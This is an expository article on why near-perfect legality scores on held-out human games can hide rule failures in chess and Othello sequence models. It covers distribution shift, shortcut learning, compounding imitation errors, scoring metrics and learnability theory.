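# Testing Game-Trained Models Beyond Human Play: How Held-Out Human Games Hide Rule Failures and How to Expose Them

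## Background: models trained on game records and the usual way of testing them

Players record a game of chess or Othello as a list of moves, and a neural network can learn from millions of these lists much as a language model learns from text. Such a network, called a *sequence model*, reads a list of moves and predicts the next move or the position that results. Its makers train it on games, usually between people, without programming in the rules. They then test it on other games between people, where recent models score almost perfectly. The same model may still get the board position wrong or propose an illegal move when the play is legal but unlike anything in those games.

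### What goes in and what comes out

In the chess opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, each item names the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. White pushes the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black does the same, and White brings out a knight. One move by one player is a *ply*, so this opening is three plies long. The notation does not name the piece or mark captures and checks, so a reader can tell that g1f3 is a knight move only by knowing that a knight stood on g1. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used this notation in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They split it into tokens, the units a model reads, with one token per square, so e2e4 becomes the two tokens e2 and e4.

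It is now Black's turn, and the rules allow 29 moves. One is f8c5, a bishop move that was illegal at the start of the game because the pawn on e7 blocked it. The pawn push e5e4 is illegal because a white pawn occupies e4. The two strings alone don't show which move is legal. That depends on the *state*, meaning everything the rules need to decide which moves are legal.

The pieces on the board are only part of the state. A player may castle (move king and rook together) only if neither piece has moved before. A pawn that has just advanced two squares can be taken by a special capture called en passant, but only on the next move. Two boards that look identical can therefore allow different moves. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) represents the state with 75 labels: one for each of the 64 squares, and eleven for the side to move, the castling rights, en passant and two move counters.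 The labels leave out earlier positions, which matter for draws by repetition. *State tracking* means working out the current state from the list of moves alone.

Some chess models don't have to work out the position from the moves, because they receive the board. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave their models a standard text string called FEN, which lists the pieces row by row and adds the side to move, the castling and en passant rights and the move counters. A model that receives only moves is more like a person playing blindfold, and Toshniwal and colleagues first circulated their paper as *Learning Chess Blindfolded*. If a model that receives the board proposes an illegal move, it has misapplied the rules to the position it was given, whereas a model that receives only moves may have misapplied the rules or had the wrong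 position to begin with.

Models also differ in what they predict. A next-move model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to make the move the player actually made more probable. The game record shows only one move per position, even if 29 were legal, and never labels a move as illegal. The model can therefore learn about legality only from what does and does not occur in the games.

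Walker and Lyons trained their state model on the full state after every ply, so each position has exactly one right answer, and the training data contain it. With a next-move model, a tester who looks only at the output must infer the state from the moves the model predicts.

### Training games, validation games and test games

Developers divide their games into three groups. They train the model on the training games, use the validation games to choose between settings and versions, and compute the final score on the *held-out test set*, which contains games from the same source that they did not train on. Walker and Lyons took ten million games from March 2025 on Lichess, a free chess site, and assigned about half a percent of them to validation by a fixed calculation on each game's identifier. Their 10,000 human test games come from the following month.

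Developers split the data by whole games because consecutive positions are so similar. The position after ply 30, for example, differs from the position after ply 31 by a single move. If developers shuffled and split individual positions instead, nearly every test position would have a close neighbor from the same game in the training set, and a model could do well by recalling that neighbor. Splitting by game prevents this because the model has not trained on any part of the test games.

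Held-out games can still contain positions from the training data, since people open their games in a limited number of ways. Ruoss and colleagues also drew their test games from a separate month, and found that 14.7% of the test boards appeared in their largest training set, most of them from very early in the game. They kept these boards because removing them would have made the test games unlike the training games. By contrast, *Chessformer* (2026), which presents a model that predicts human moves from the board, reports results on a test set that omits the first ten moves of every game because they are too easy to memorize. Toshniwal and colleagues removed duplicate games and tested on openings of games that did not occur in training.

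These precautions all concern copying and do not change the *action distribution* π(a | s), which is the share of times that players choose legal move a in board state s. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, most people answer b8c6, which defends the attacked pawn with a knight. Hardly anyone answers h7h5, which is also legal. Under *random legal play*, where every legal move is equally likely, both moves have probability 1/29. The difference between human and random play compounds with every ply, and random games soon reach positions that human games almost never do.

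A score on held-out human games is an average over the positions that arise when π chooses the moves for both sides, and the training games came from the same π. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain why machine learning relies on this arrangement. A model has no built-in way to tell a correlation from a cause. But if the training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution, every correlation that held in training also holds in the test, so the test score is a reasonable estimate of performance on further examples of the same kind. This guarantee doesn't extend to examples from a different distribution. If another player chooses the moves, the average is over different positions, so the score may change even though the rules and the model stay the same.

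Games that come from the same kind of play as the training games are *in-distribution*, and games from a different kind of play under the same rules are *off-distribution*. A held-out human test is in-distribution by construction. This suits programs meant to imitate people, and models like *Chessformer* are usually scored on how often they predict the move a person made. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the way developers split the data determines which form of generalization they measure, and that random splits can give optimistic estimates. A score on human games is misleading only when someone treats it as a measure of how well the model has learned the rules.

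### Why researchers use board games

Most of what language models do is hard to check. When a model continues a story, for example, nobody has an exact list of the facts that should hold at that point, or of the sentences those facts permit. Toshniwal and colleagues turned to chess for this reason. Its notation describes a small, deterministic world, and a few lines of code can replay any list of moves and return the true state of the board. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) likewise notes that readily available software can decide whether a move is valid. A tester can therefore mark millions of answers without a human judge or any dispute over the right answer.

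The same software that lists the legal moves in a position can also pick one and play it, so a tester can generate as many legal games as needed, choosing moves by any method, and have an exact answer key for each. Few other domains allow this. In medicine or law, testers have to obtain unusual data and have experts label them.

Chess and Othello are also too large to memorize, which small formal puzzles may not be. Neither game has noise, chance or hidden information, and Walker and Lyons warn against taking success in chess as evidence of a general ability to model the world. It is safer to draw conclusions from failure, because a model that cannot keep track of a fully known board after millions of examples has a real weakness that noisy data cannot explain.

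### Where the method comes from

Hobbyists trained language models on chess games before researchers did. Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020), in *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, turned about 23,000 recorded games into simple English sentences, trained the language model GPT-2 on them, and wrote a program to test whether the moves it generated were legal. They were asking a sociological question, whether a model's output reflects the habits of the people behind its training data, and they used chess as a case where the truth was known.

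Toshniwal and colleagues studied state tracking directly. They took 200,000 games for training, 15,000 for development, 15,000 for testing and another 50,000 for probing from a set of about 2.5 million human games. In their notation, every move begins with the square a piece leaves, so a tester can add a starting square to an unfinished game and let the model predict the destination. For example, if the tester adds f8 after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, the legal completions are e7, d6, c5, b4 and a3, the squares the bishop on f8 can reach. A model that has lost track of which piece is on f8, or of what blocks its path, is unlikely to name a legal square reliably. The test therefore gives some evidence of how well the model tracks the board, without requiring access to the network's internals.

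The tester can also choose a piece that the human player did not move. In positions from human games the model had not seen, it named a legal destination 97.7% of the time when given the starting square of the piece the player moved, and 91.9% of the time when given the square of a different piece. The error rate more than tripled, from 2.3% to 8.1%, even though only the choice of piece departed from human play.

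A year later, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to Othello in *Emergent World Representations*, citing the chess work as their starting point. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs change color. The game starts with four discs in the center, leaving 60 squares to play on. The model, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 words, one per square. It is given no board, no disc colors and no information about how the squares are arranged, such as that C4 lies below B4. Since one move can flip discs in several directions, it is hard to tell from a list of squares which player owns each disc without working through the captures.

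Li and colleagues randomly split about 140,000 human championship games into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and trained one version of the model on the 80%. They trained another version on 20 million artificial games made of random legal moves. To test each version, they gave it every unfinished stretch of every unseen game and checked whether its most probable next move was legal. This measure is *top-move legality*. Both versions did far better on it than an untrained network, and the version trained on random games did better than the one trained on human games.

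They also ran a stricter test for copying than a split by game. Othello has four possible first moves, and they built a new training set that excluded every game beginning with one of them, C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the resulting model still proposed an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, which memorized sequences cannot explain. The test shows that the model can handle new sequences of a familiar kind, but it barely changes the action distribution, because the players in both the training and test games still choose at random after the first move.

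Later work has moved on from the results of these two designs but kept much of their form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied how the trained Othello-GPT encodes the board internally. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained other language models on the same two collections of games and scored them by the same legality check. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models that learn several variants of Othello at once, keeping the size and shape of the original network and 20 million generated games per game type.

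### Scores near the ceiling

Legality has become an easy test on human games. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that the top move of its model, Allie, was valid in 100.0% of test positions from Lichess, and in 100.0% of those where the player was in check and had few legal replies. Mészáros and colleagues, whose model receives the board, also found 100% on two sets of 1,000 familiar positions. Walker and Lyons, who score whole states instead of moves, report that their largest models exceed 99.9% accuracy on unseen human games. Researchers still measure legality on held-out games. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (November 2026) records how much probability its chess models place on legal moves at the first check in each of 1,704 held-out games.

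In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained next-move models on large collections of human games, computer games and random games. Tested on unseen games of its own kind, each model trained on the largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then searched for legal move sequences that would lead a model to respond with an illegal move, and they found such sequences for every model they trained. A near-perfect score on unseen human games therefore doesn't show that a model will always make legal moves.

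## Why a high score on human games may not carry over to other legal play

A model that does well on human games can fail on other legal ones for two reasons. First, even a modest change in how players choose moves leads to almost entirely different games. Second, a model trained only on human games can be wrong about positions in those different games with little effect on its training loss or test score.

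### How differences between players compound

Chess and Othello have no dice or hidden cards, so the players' choices alone determine which game takes place. With π again standing for the action distribution, the probability of a whole game of n plies is the product of the probabilities of its moves:

P(m₁ … mₙ) = π(m₁ | s₀) × π(m₂ | s₁) × … × π(mₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₀ is the starting position, and the rules fix each later state. The factors in this product vary between players, and the differences multiply. Suppose one player is 10% more likely than another to choose each move of a certain game. The first player is then 45 times as likely to produce the game's first 40 plies, and about 2,000 times as likely to produce its first 80.

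Human and random play differ by much more than 10% per ply. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that every position has 30 legal moves and that people choose evenly among four of them. Each of those four moves has probability 1/4 in human play and 1/30 in random play, a ratio of 7.5, which grows to 7.5⁴⁰, or about 10³⁵, over 40 plies. A random game has a 13% chance of staying within the human choices for one ply, about one chance in 24,000 for five plies, and about one in 10³⁵ for forty. The ratio per ply varies in real games, since a player in check may have a single legal move and a player in a quiet position may have a dozen reasonable ones, but the overall ratio still grows exponentially with the number of plies.

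This figure measures only how different the games are, not how many errors a model will make. Different move orders can lead to the same position. Human test games are also mostly new sequences after the opening, yet models handle them well. A model that had learned the rules would handle random games equally well.

### How an average hides a weak region

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model errs in 0.01% of familiar positions and 5% of unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar positions make up 0.1% of human play and 60% of random play. The overall error rate weights each region by its share of the positions:

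Human games: 0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 5% ≈ 0.015%

Random games: 0.4 × 0.01% + 0.6 × 5% ≈ 3.0%

The model scores 99.985% on human games and 97.0% on random games. Its weaknesses are the same in both tests, but its error rate is 200 times as high in the random one because the positions come in different proportions. The human score would hardly change even if the weak region were much worse:

| Error rate in unfamiliar positions | Score on human games | Score on random games |
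|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (no weak region) | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 99.985% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 99.94% | 70.0% |

Out of 10,000 positions from human games, about ten would be unfamiliar. A model that got half of such positions wrong would score only 0.05 percentage points lower on human games than a model without this weakness. A model with a 5% error rate on unfamiliar positions would have a 60% chance of getting all ten right. A larger test on human games would measure the average score more precisely, but unfamiliar positions would still make up the same small share of the test.

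*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, choosing any column that still has room, until the grid is full. The model ignores all previous moves, so it has no information about the board, and picks a column at random. If the grid has 1,000 rows, its pick is legal in more than 99% of all states, because few states have a full column.

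How often the model picks a full column depends on how the players play. If they fill the columns one after another, one column is full after 1,000 moves, two are full after 2,000, and six are full for the last 1,000. Over the whole game, only 57% of the model's picks are legal, although the rules and the model are the same as before.

### What the human score guarantees

One general guarantee does connect the two scores. Let p(x) be the probability that human play produces the list of moves x, q(x) the probability that the new kind of play produces it, and e(x) the probability that the model errs after reading it. The error rate under the new play is

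Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ [q(x) / p(x)] p(x) e(x) ≤ R × Σ p(x) e(x)

where R is the largest value of q(x)/p(x). The new error rate is therefore at most R times the old one. In the two-region example, if each region keeps the same mix of positions, the ratio is 0.4 for familiar positions and 600 for unfamiliar ones. R is then 600, and the new error rate can be at most 600 × 0.015%, or 9%. The actual rate was 3%, so the bound is loose but still informative.

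The bound is useless for whole games. R compares random play with human play, so it is largest for games full of moves that people avoid. Suppose each position has 30 legal moves, and people choose one of four usual moves 99% of the time and divide the last 1% evenly among the other 26. Each unusual move then has a probability of about 0.0004 in human play and 0.033 in random play, a ratio of about 87. For a game of 40 such moves, the ratio exceeds 10⁷⁷. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, the bound is informative only if the error rate on human games is below 10⁻⁷⁷, which no test could establish. If people never make some legal move, R is infinite.

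When R is huge, a model with a near-perfect score on human games can get almost any score on random games, depending on what it learned in training. Even a huge R doesn't predict failure, since a program that applies the rules makes no errors under any kind of play.

### What next-move training leaves out

For each position in the training games, a next-move model's loss is −log M(m), where M(m) is the probability the model gave to the player's move m. How the model divides the remaining probability among other moves does not affect the loss. For example, if the player chose b8c6 after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 and the model gave that move a probability of 0.7, the loss is about 0.36 whether the remaining 0.3 went to h7h5, which is legal but poor, or to e5e4, which is illegal.

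Over many games, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the players' own. Players almost never make illegal moves or strategically bad ones, so a model that minimizes this loss gives both a probability near zero. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that next-token training on high-quality games does not let a model distinguish between the two.

With unlimited data, that claim is slightly too strong, because somebody eventually plays h7h5 and nobody ever plays e5e4. But if people make a move once in a million opportunities, a model needs millions of comparable positions to detect the difference. Models also learn a good deal about legality indirectly. For example, bishops move diagonally in every game, and a model that captures this pattern predicts human moves better. Models learn least this way about moves that people would reject anyway, because they can predict well there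 without knowing whether those moves are legal.

In familiar positions, this confusion rarely makes the model's top move illegal, because some good legal move has a far higher probability than any other move. In an unfamiliar position, no move may have a high probability, so an illegal move can rank first by being only slightly more probable than the legal ones.

This is not the whole explanation, because showing a model which moves are legal is not enough to prevent illegal ones. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their models to spread probability evenly over the pieces that could legally move, and then evenly over the squares that the selected piece could reach. They still found legal sequences after which each of these models chose an illegal move.

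### Shortcuts that fit familiar positions

The training data for the state models that Walker and Lyons trained did not have this ambiguity, because it contained the full correct state after every ply. The models are still less accurate on random legal games than on human ones, likely because they rely partly on *shortcuts*, learned patterns that give right answers on familiar games without following the rules.

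Castling offers a hypothetical example. The notation records only the king's move, so White's kingside castling appears as e1g1, and the reader has to know that the rook also moves from h1 to f1. Early in human games, e1g1 almost always means castling, so a model could learn to move the rook whenever e1g1 appears early and almost always be right. In a random game, the king may already have left e1, and a queen or another rook may be there instead. If that piece moves to g1, the rook on h1 stays where it is, and the shortcut gives the wrong board. To follow the rule, a model has to take account of which piece is on e1.

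*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how this can happen even with perfect labels. It uses small systems in which a fixed rule turns the current state and the next input into a new state. Chess has the same form, with moves as inputs, but vastly more states. An ordinary program would apply the rule once per input. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes the whole sequence through a fixed number of layers. There are usually far fewer layers than inputs, so it can't devote one layer to each step.

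Liu and colleagues trained transformers with one to sixteen layers on 19 of these systems, using sequences of 100 random inputs labeled with the correct state at every step. For every system, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences. The models had trained on at most a million of the more than 10³⁰ possible sequences, so memorization can't account for the result.

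They then changed how often each input occurred. In the simplest system, parity, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the state records whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A model that follows the rule flips a single bit whenever a 1 arrives. A transformer can instead count all the 1s at once and convert the total into "odd" or "even", which works as long as it has learned the conversion for that total. In training, half of the inputs were 1s, so the totals after 100 inputs cluster around 50. A total of 80 or more has a probability below one in a billion, but it becomes typical if 80% of the inputs are 1s.

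Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half. Liu and colleagues traced the errors to totals that were rare in training, as the counting explanation predicts. The parity rule stayed the same while the frequencies of the inputs changed. Similarly, replacing human chess players with random ones changes how often different positions occur without changing the rules.

Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean any solution that needs far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. Such a solution can be exactly right, whereas the word usually refers to a misleading pattern. They prove that a transformer can simulate any system of this kind with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, by combining steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A shallow network therefore won't necessarily fail on unusual inputs. It can fail when training produces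 only part of a correct shortcut, such as a conversion table that covers only the common totals.

A recurrent network, which updates a stored state one input at a time, kept perfect accuracy on the same parity tests. So did a transformer that Liu and colleagues trained to write out intermediate states. But parity has only two states, and the advantage is less clear in chess, where the recurrent models of Walker and Lyons also lose accuracy on random games.

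The internals of an Othello model also provide some evidence of shortcuts. jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024) examined an Othello-GPT trained on random legal games in their interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Their best guess is that the model works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One rule applies when a player places a disc on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the model's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 toward one owner. If B4 or C4 has the wrong color, the rule misfires and the model reaches the correct answer only in later layers.

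They also found "clock neurons", units that respond more to the move number than to which moves the players made. The move number is a useful clue because corner moves are impossible during the first few moves and more often legal late in the game. But how soon play reaches the edges depends on the players, so the clue is less reliable when new games develop differently from the training games.

This evidence is weaker than it may look. The model was trained on random games, so the analysis doesn't show which shortcuts a model would learn from human games. The model's top move is also illegal only about 0.01% of the time. The report does not rule out that the network contains a compact algorithm alongside the local rules. One commenter objected that an ordinary program for finding legal moves that ran all its checks in parallel would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules. Another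 noted that a transformer cannot feed the board it has finished computing for one ply into the calculation for the next, which may force it to work with partial guesses.

Both comments are reasonable. A collection of local rules that covers every case is a correct algorithm, even if it looks untidy. It is hard to tell whether the collection has gaps by examining the model's internals, and easier to test the model on games that would expose them.

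### Errors that build on earlier errors

Robotics researchers ran into a related problem well before anyone trained language models on chess. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, such as how a person steers a car. The simplest form, behavior cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Training a model to predict the next move in human games is behavior cloning with the players as the experts.

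Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a program's own actions influence what it encounters next, which breaks the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They showed that errors can then compound, with a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the number of steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a simple form of the result. Suppose the program departs from the expert with probability ε per step in situations the expert reaches. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the program's expected total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and it may lead to situations unlike the training data, where the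 program may go wrong at every remaining step.

With ε = 0.01% and T = 80, mistakes that had no effect on later steps would average Tε, or 0.008 per game. The bound allows 0.64, which is 80 times as many. The bound can't be improved in general, because in some problems the number of mistakes grows with the square of T.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Developers first train the program on the expert's actions. They then let the program act, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert what to do in each one, add the answers to the training data and train again. After several rounds, the data include situations that follow from the program's own mistakes.

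The extra cost is then roughly uTε. Here ε is measured on situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. DAgger did better than earlier methods on the video games Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares ways of training agents that see only part of their surroundings, and DAgger performed best on every task there.

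Later theory makes quadratic growth look less inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed training with the logarithmic loss, which next-move models use, and assumed that some setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, plain behavior cloning's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, and methods like DAgger have no general advantage. But human players don't all make the same move in the same position. For experts who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

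The assumption that the model can reproduce the expert exactly may matter even more. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* suggest that misspecification, where this assumption fails, is a more basic cause of growing error than a shortage of data. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that misspecification can make error grow with sequence length even if the model never receives its own output as input. In the paper's example, a single parameter has to fit both a common situation and a rare one. Over a long sequence, the rare situation adds so much to the training loss that the best-fitting value is less accurate in the common one.

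Jiang and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about how much a model's exposure to its own errors matters in practice. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors appear to compound less severely when actions are discrete, as in board games, than in continuous tasks such as controlling a robot arm. The T²ε formula therefore describes a worst case and would poorly predict how a chess model will behave.

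### Drift and imposed moves

The imitation-learning results concern *drift*, in which a model's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. A next-move model can drift when it generates a game, because each move it produces becomes part of its input for the next. Walker and Lyons's state models can't drift this way because their input is always the game's actual moves, never their own predictions. Their errors on random games can therefore only come from moves they didn't produce.

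The usual test on human games doesn't allow drift either. After each move, the tester scores the model's prediction of the next move, discards it and continues with the move the person made. A poor prediction at ply 10 therefore doesn't affect the model's input at ply 11. A next-move model can score well on recorded games and still drift when it has to produce a whole game itself.

Opponents and testers can also lead a model into unfamiliar positions even when it has made no mistake. In the earlier illustration, suppose one side plays like a person and the other moves at random, so that only 20 of the 40 plies are random. The chance that the random side matches human choices throughout is still about one in 3 × 10¹⁷, however well the other side plays. A tester can also replace the model's proposed move with another legal one and have the model continue from there, as Vafa and colleagues did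 with *detours*.

A game in which the model plays both sides can reveal drift, but it is a weak test of how the model responds to moves it didn't choose. If the model mostly makes typical human moves, it may stay on familiar lines and never reach the positions it can't handle.

The same limit applies to DAgger as a remedy. It would be easy to use in a board game, because a program that applies the rules could replace the expert and supply the exact state or the list of legal moves for any position. But if the model chooses all the moves in the new training games, those games will cover only the positions that its own play leads to, and a random opponent would soon reach others. To prepare a model for imposed moves, developers would have to add games that include them.

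## Choosing what to score: legal moves, exact states and equal treatment of equal positions

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, White has 27 legal moves. Suppose a next-move model ranks a legal move first but gives a tenth of its probability to illegal ones, and a state model gets every square right except one, where it leaves out a knight. Each model does well on some of the scores in the table and badly on others. The first three scores apply to predicted moves and the last three to predicted states, ordered from most lenient to strictest within each group.

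| Score | What counts as correct | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-move legality | The most probable move is legal | Where the rest of the probability goes |
| Probability on illegal moves | The total is zero | Legal moves the model would never play |
| Coverage of legal moves | Every legal move ranks above every illegal one | Errors in the state that don't affect the next move |
| Share of squares correct | Each square, scored separately | Castling and en passant rights |
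| Exact-state accuracy | Every part of the state at one ply | Whether errors fall in a few games or in most |
| Whole-game accuracy | Every part of the state at every ply | How large the first error was and when it came |

### Scores for moves

Checking that the most probable move is legal is enough only if the program always plays that move. Many programs instead sample moves from the model's probabilities. If 2% of the probability falls on illegal moves at each turn, such a program has a 55% chance of making at least one illegal move in 40 turns. To find the illegal share, a tester adds up the probabilities of all the legal moves and subtracts the sum from one. When a move consists of two tokens, its probability is the probability of the starting square times the probability of the destination given that start.

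Testers also have to decide how to score a model's prediction that the game is over. Balogh and Jelasity count it as a rule violation if legal moves remain. They also gave their models 11,000 unseen games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, and checked whether each model predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier. The next-move model they trained on 16 million Lichess games passed this test in 31% of the games, although 99.85% of its moves in ordinary test games were legal. Training on games that stop early does not seem to explain the result. About 70% of the Lichess training games do, mostly because someone resigned, but a model trained on games by the chess program Stockfish, none of which stop early, passed in only 25%.

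Coverage concerns the moves a model ranks below its first choice. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* measures it with R-precision. The tester supplies a starting square, counts the legal destinations (R), and checks what share of the model's R most probable squares are legal. In the position above, the bishop on f1 can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6, so R is 5, and a model with four of these among its top five squares scores 80%. The model whose top destination was legal 97.7% of the time had an R-precision of 85.6%. The paper attributes the lower figure to training on real games, in which players choose meaningful moves rather than any legal move.

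Low coverage is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the rules, because even a model that imitates people perfectly might rank some legal moves below illegal ones. Coverage is more informative for models trained on random legal play, where every legal move should be equally likely.

Recording the kind of illegal move also helps. The kinds Balogh and Jelasity distinguish include moving from an empty square, moving an opponent's piece, moving a stuck piece and moving a piece in a direction it can't go. Only the first two clearly show that the model represents the board incorrectly. An attempt to move a stuck piece may result from a misplaced blocking piece in that representation, or from a failure to apply the rule about answering a check.

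### Scores for states

The share of squares predicted correctly is a generous score because consecutive positions differ so little. A model that misses an ordinary move still gets 62 of 64 squares right, or 97%. Late in a game, when ten pieces remain, a model that predicts that every square is empty scores 84%.

Exact-state accuracy counts a state as correct only if every label in it is correct. Walker and Lyons tested a transformer with 18 million parameters on random legal games and found that it predicted 99.05% of labels correctly, but only 59.45% of complete states and 1.79% of complete games. That label accuracy leaves an average of 0.7 wrong labels out of 75 per position. A game counts as correct only if all its states are correct, and the games average 328 plies. The scores also diverge on human games, where a transformer with 8 million parameters got 99.45% of labels, 74.44% of states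 and 11.91% of games right.

Whole-game accuracy depends heavily on game length. If a model errs independently in 0.1% of positions, it gets every position right in 92% of 80-ply games and 72% of 328-ply games, so testers should compare whole-game accuracy only between sets of games with similar lengths.

Exact-state accuracy also weights every label equally, so a wrong move counter lowers the score as much as a missing queen. This can change which model looks best. Of the four largest main models that Walker and Lyons tested on random games, the recurrent Gated DeltaNet had the lowest exact-state accuracy, 61.2% against the transformer's 72.9%. When they left out the two move counters, Gated DeltaNet scored 87.4% and the transformer 81.1%. Gated DeltaNet mostly had trouble counting moves in long games. A tester interested in legal moves should therefore report accuracy for the board, the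 rights and the counters separately as well as together.

### Soundness and completeness

All these scores are averages over some collection of games. *Soundness* is a stricter property that doesn't depend on the collection. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a move list s, and m(s) the move the model plays. Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if m(s) is in W(s) for every legal list s that leaves at least one legal move. Soundness therefore depends on how the model picks its moves, and the same model can be sound when it always plays its most probable move but unsound when it draws moves at random.

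No sample of games can prove that a model is sound, though one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. If a model makes no errors in n independent positions, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n for the kind of play sampled. For ten thousand positions without an error, that limit is about 0.03%, and it doesn't apply to other kinds of play.

A model has the converse property, *completeness*, if it can produce every legal move after every legal list. A program that always plays its most probable move is never complete, because it produces only one move per position. A program that always plays the alphabetically first legal move is sound but useless as an account of the rules. Vafa and colleagues say a model has recovered the rules only if it is both sound and complete.

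There is a theoretical reason to set soundness as the goal. In 1967 Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only valid examples from an unknown language, where a language is any set of strings, such as the set of legal chess games. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, restate the problem as a game. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one, so that every string eventually appears. The learner guesses the language after each string and succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can succeed in general, even for the simple languages that finite-state machines can describe.

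A simpler version of the proof uses integers instead of strings. The candidates are "all integers" and, for each integer a, "all integers from a upward". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". The learner must eventually guess this, since it may be the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then reveals −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the true answer is "all integers", yet the learner has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

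*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) traces the problem to the fact that no valid example can contradict a learner's guess that contains the whole true language plus invalid strings. For instance, a rulebook that lets a king castle after it has moved is consistent with every legal chess game. Exposing the error would require a record of what is forbidden, which game records don't contain.

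Producing valid examples is much easier. In the integer game, a learner that has seen 0 to 10 can safely answer 11, which belongs to every remaining candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm can do this for any countable list of infinite languages. After finitely many examples, everything it produces is new and valid, though it never identifies the language. The algorithm must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, and the true language must be on the list.

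To avoid errors, the algorithm may restrict its output to an ever narrower part of the language, losing breadth. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports a later result that generation with the strongest form of breadth is as hard as identifying the language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of intermediate tasks, ordered by how much of the language the learner must cover.

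The main theorem lets the learner choose what to produce, but a chess model has to continue the moves already played. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the result to such prompts under further conditions. One version requires every candidate language to allow arbitrarily long continuations of the prompt. Another needs only one valid continuation, but the learner must be able to answer a harder kind of question about the candidates.

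They also show that no fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner can continue a prompt correctly, even with only two candidate languages. Suppose both languages contain every string that starts with "a". One also contains the odd-length strings that start with "b", and the other contains the even-length ones. After seeing a million strings that start with "a", a learner still can't tell whether a string that starts with "b" should have odd or even length. Human games leave a similar but milder gap, since pieces move by the same rules in every opening.

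Balogh and Jelasity rely on these theorems when they test for soundness alone. The theorems justify that priority but don't settle what a particular chess model can learn, because they concern worst-case adversaries and unlimited examples. Under official rules, a chess game also ends automatically after 75 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so the set of legal games is finite, and Gold's impossibility result doesn't apply to collections of finite languages. But a learner that relied on this would have to see nearly every possible game first. The theorems also assume that the learner sees only valid examples, while the state models of Walker and Lyons receive the full answer after every ply.

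### Why near-perfect legality can mean so little

In the column game described earlier, which Vafa and colleagues call cumulative Connect-4, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of states when the grid has 1,000 rows.

Different boards in this game can allow the same moves for a very long time. If one board has a single disc in the first column and another has a single disc in the second, every sequence of up to 999 further moves is legal on both. But a thousandth further disc in the first column is legal only on the second board. A test of the next move alone therefore can't show whether the model distinguishes the two boards.

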